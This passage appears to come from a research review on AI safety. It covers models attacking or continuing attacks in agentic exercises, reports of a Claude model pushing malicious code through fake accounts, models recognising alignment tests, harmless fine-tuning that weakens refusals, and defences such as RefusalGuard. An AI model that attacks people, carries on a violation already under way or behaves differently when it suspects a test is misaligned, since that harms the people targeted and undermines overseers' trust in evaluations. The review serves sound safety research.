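| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
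| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero reflect different reasoning. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work.

GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver an attack in these exercises, but they often continued the attack in the replayed incident, even with clarifications that led them to call it harmful when asked. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the replays also count preparation as continuing. Still, a model that rarely starts a violation may be much worse at stopping one already under way. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in chat when they supplied the first few words of a harmful answer.

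The newer Claude models may have improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret. In 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

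An agent that behaves well on its own initiative also won't necessarily refuse a malicious user. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in AISI's exercises, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. In ordinary chat, Opus 5.5 was roughly as safe as Opus 5.

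### Further training on unrelated tasks

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which has happened, so Cao and colleagues measured harm recognition and refusal separately.

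They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. Two, Alpaca and Dolly, contained general instructions, and the other three contained programming tasks, school mathematics and medical questions. Most runs used 1,600 examples and trained only a small add-on to the model. Including repeats and some runs that updated every parameter, they produced 138 fine-tuned models.

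To measure refusal, they gave each model 288 harmful requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models.

To measure harm recognition, they took the probes fitted to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. For each position they calculated

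d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation,

and divided the result by the original model's d′. A value of 1 means that the old probe separates the two groups as well as before. A newly fitted probe would show only that the information was still somewhere in the model, not that it was still in the same form.

| Median separation, compared with the original model | Refusal kept | Refusal weakened |
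|---|---|---|
| End of the request (harm) | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| End of the prompt (refusal) | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Harm recognition persisted in every model. One version of Ministral 8B complied with 92% of the harmful requests, yet the old probe still separated them from harmless ones almost perfectly. At the end of the prompt, however, harmful requests had moved closer to the harmless ones, and the requests that a model answered had moved furthest. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation at the end of the prompt had halved after 25 of the 200 training steps.

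These results fit the idea that models learn to recognize harm in pretraining and that post-training connects this recognition to behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to weaken the connection but leave the recognition intact. However, Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and part of the change is unrelated to safety, since a probe for request length also lost separation at the end of the prompt, though less. The harm signal isn't always preserved either. On requests from other sources, it fell to 0.84 in the models with weakened refusal.

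Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of the add-on runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points, while mathematics and medical questions mostly had little effect. Wang and colleagues had traced similar damage to harmless requests that the model initially refused. That can't fully explain Alpaca's effect, because chat models rarely refuse the everyday requests it contains. Everyday instructions may do more damage than mathematics problems because they are closer in form to harmful requests.

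### An attempt to protect refusal

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to prevent this damage during fine-tuning. They first find a small set of directions in the original model's hidden states that are responsible for refusal. They then keep the original parameters frozen and train small edits to the hidden states, with an extra penalty

‖P(h̃ − h)‖²,

where h is the hidden state before the edit, h̃ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The model can learn the new task by changing in other directions at no cost. The penalty uses the customer's own training examples, so it adds no forbidden text to them.

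In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did against the original models, and performance on the new tasks remained competitive. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty is right to protect the refusal signal, since that signal weakened in their models and the harm signal did not. However, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri analyzed the damage from fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and harmless data may not damage refusal in the same way.

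A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could apply such a penalty to every job. Someone who downloads an open model can leave it out, so the model's developer has to build in resistance earlier. Safety pretraining is one candidate, because the models Maini and colleagues trained this way kept more of their refusals after later training on mathematics.

### Does alignment training generalize poorly?

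Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*). The post sets out research priorities and doesn't report an experiment, but the team helps investigate Anthropic's own incidents, so its judgment deserves some weight.

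Training has clearly transferred to new situations in some cases. For example, training Claude to advise users on dilemmas improved its own conduct as an agent. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found transfer more widely in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise fixes for 10 known failures, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one failure at a time. It proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tried to raise the model's scores on public safety benchmarks without harming its general ability.

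The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

These findings are compatible with Lindsey's statement because the two concern different kinds of new situations. Chen and colleagues targeted a failure that somebody had already defined and measured, then looked for the same failure under other conditions. Lindsey is concerned with character, which should also govern situations that nobody has thought to test. The attack on the software maintainer was such a situation for AISI, which hadn't thought it necessary to rule out that kind of conduct.

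### Would harmful examples have prevented these failures?

Models trained with harmful examples lose their boundaries in many of the same ways as models trained without them. With every method tested in *Self-ReSET*, Qwen3 8B remained weaker against jailbreaks than against direct requests, and practising recovery from its own unsafe reasoning narrowed the gap only a little. The same practice nearly closed the gap for DeepSeek 7B, so training on harmful text can help models resist jailbreaks, but not reliably.

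Further training can also undo a boundary that a model learned from harmful examples. Guan and colleagues used unsafe rejected replies to protect models against one jailbreak, but the protection disappeared when they then trained the models on ordinary instructions. The original models in Cao and colleagues' study had gone through different kinds of post-training, and all showed the same pattern. Cao and colleagues leave a controlled comparison of training methods to future work.

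When models use tools, whether a boundary holds seems to depend more on which situations the training covers than on whether it includes violations. Anthropic's earlier models misbehaved as agents after safety training that was almost all chats, and adding unused tools to the same harmful requests helped somewhat. If AISI's hypothesis about Mythos 5 is right, the problem is that training rewarded finishing the task, and examples of forbidden actions marked as bad might not outweigh that reward.

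Stopping a violation that has already begun is the one skill that safe replies to new requests clearly don't teach. The model can't practise it if the developer never allows forbidden content to be generated. This could be a serious loss in long tasks with tools, where the model's own earlier steps may already have crossed the boundary.
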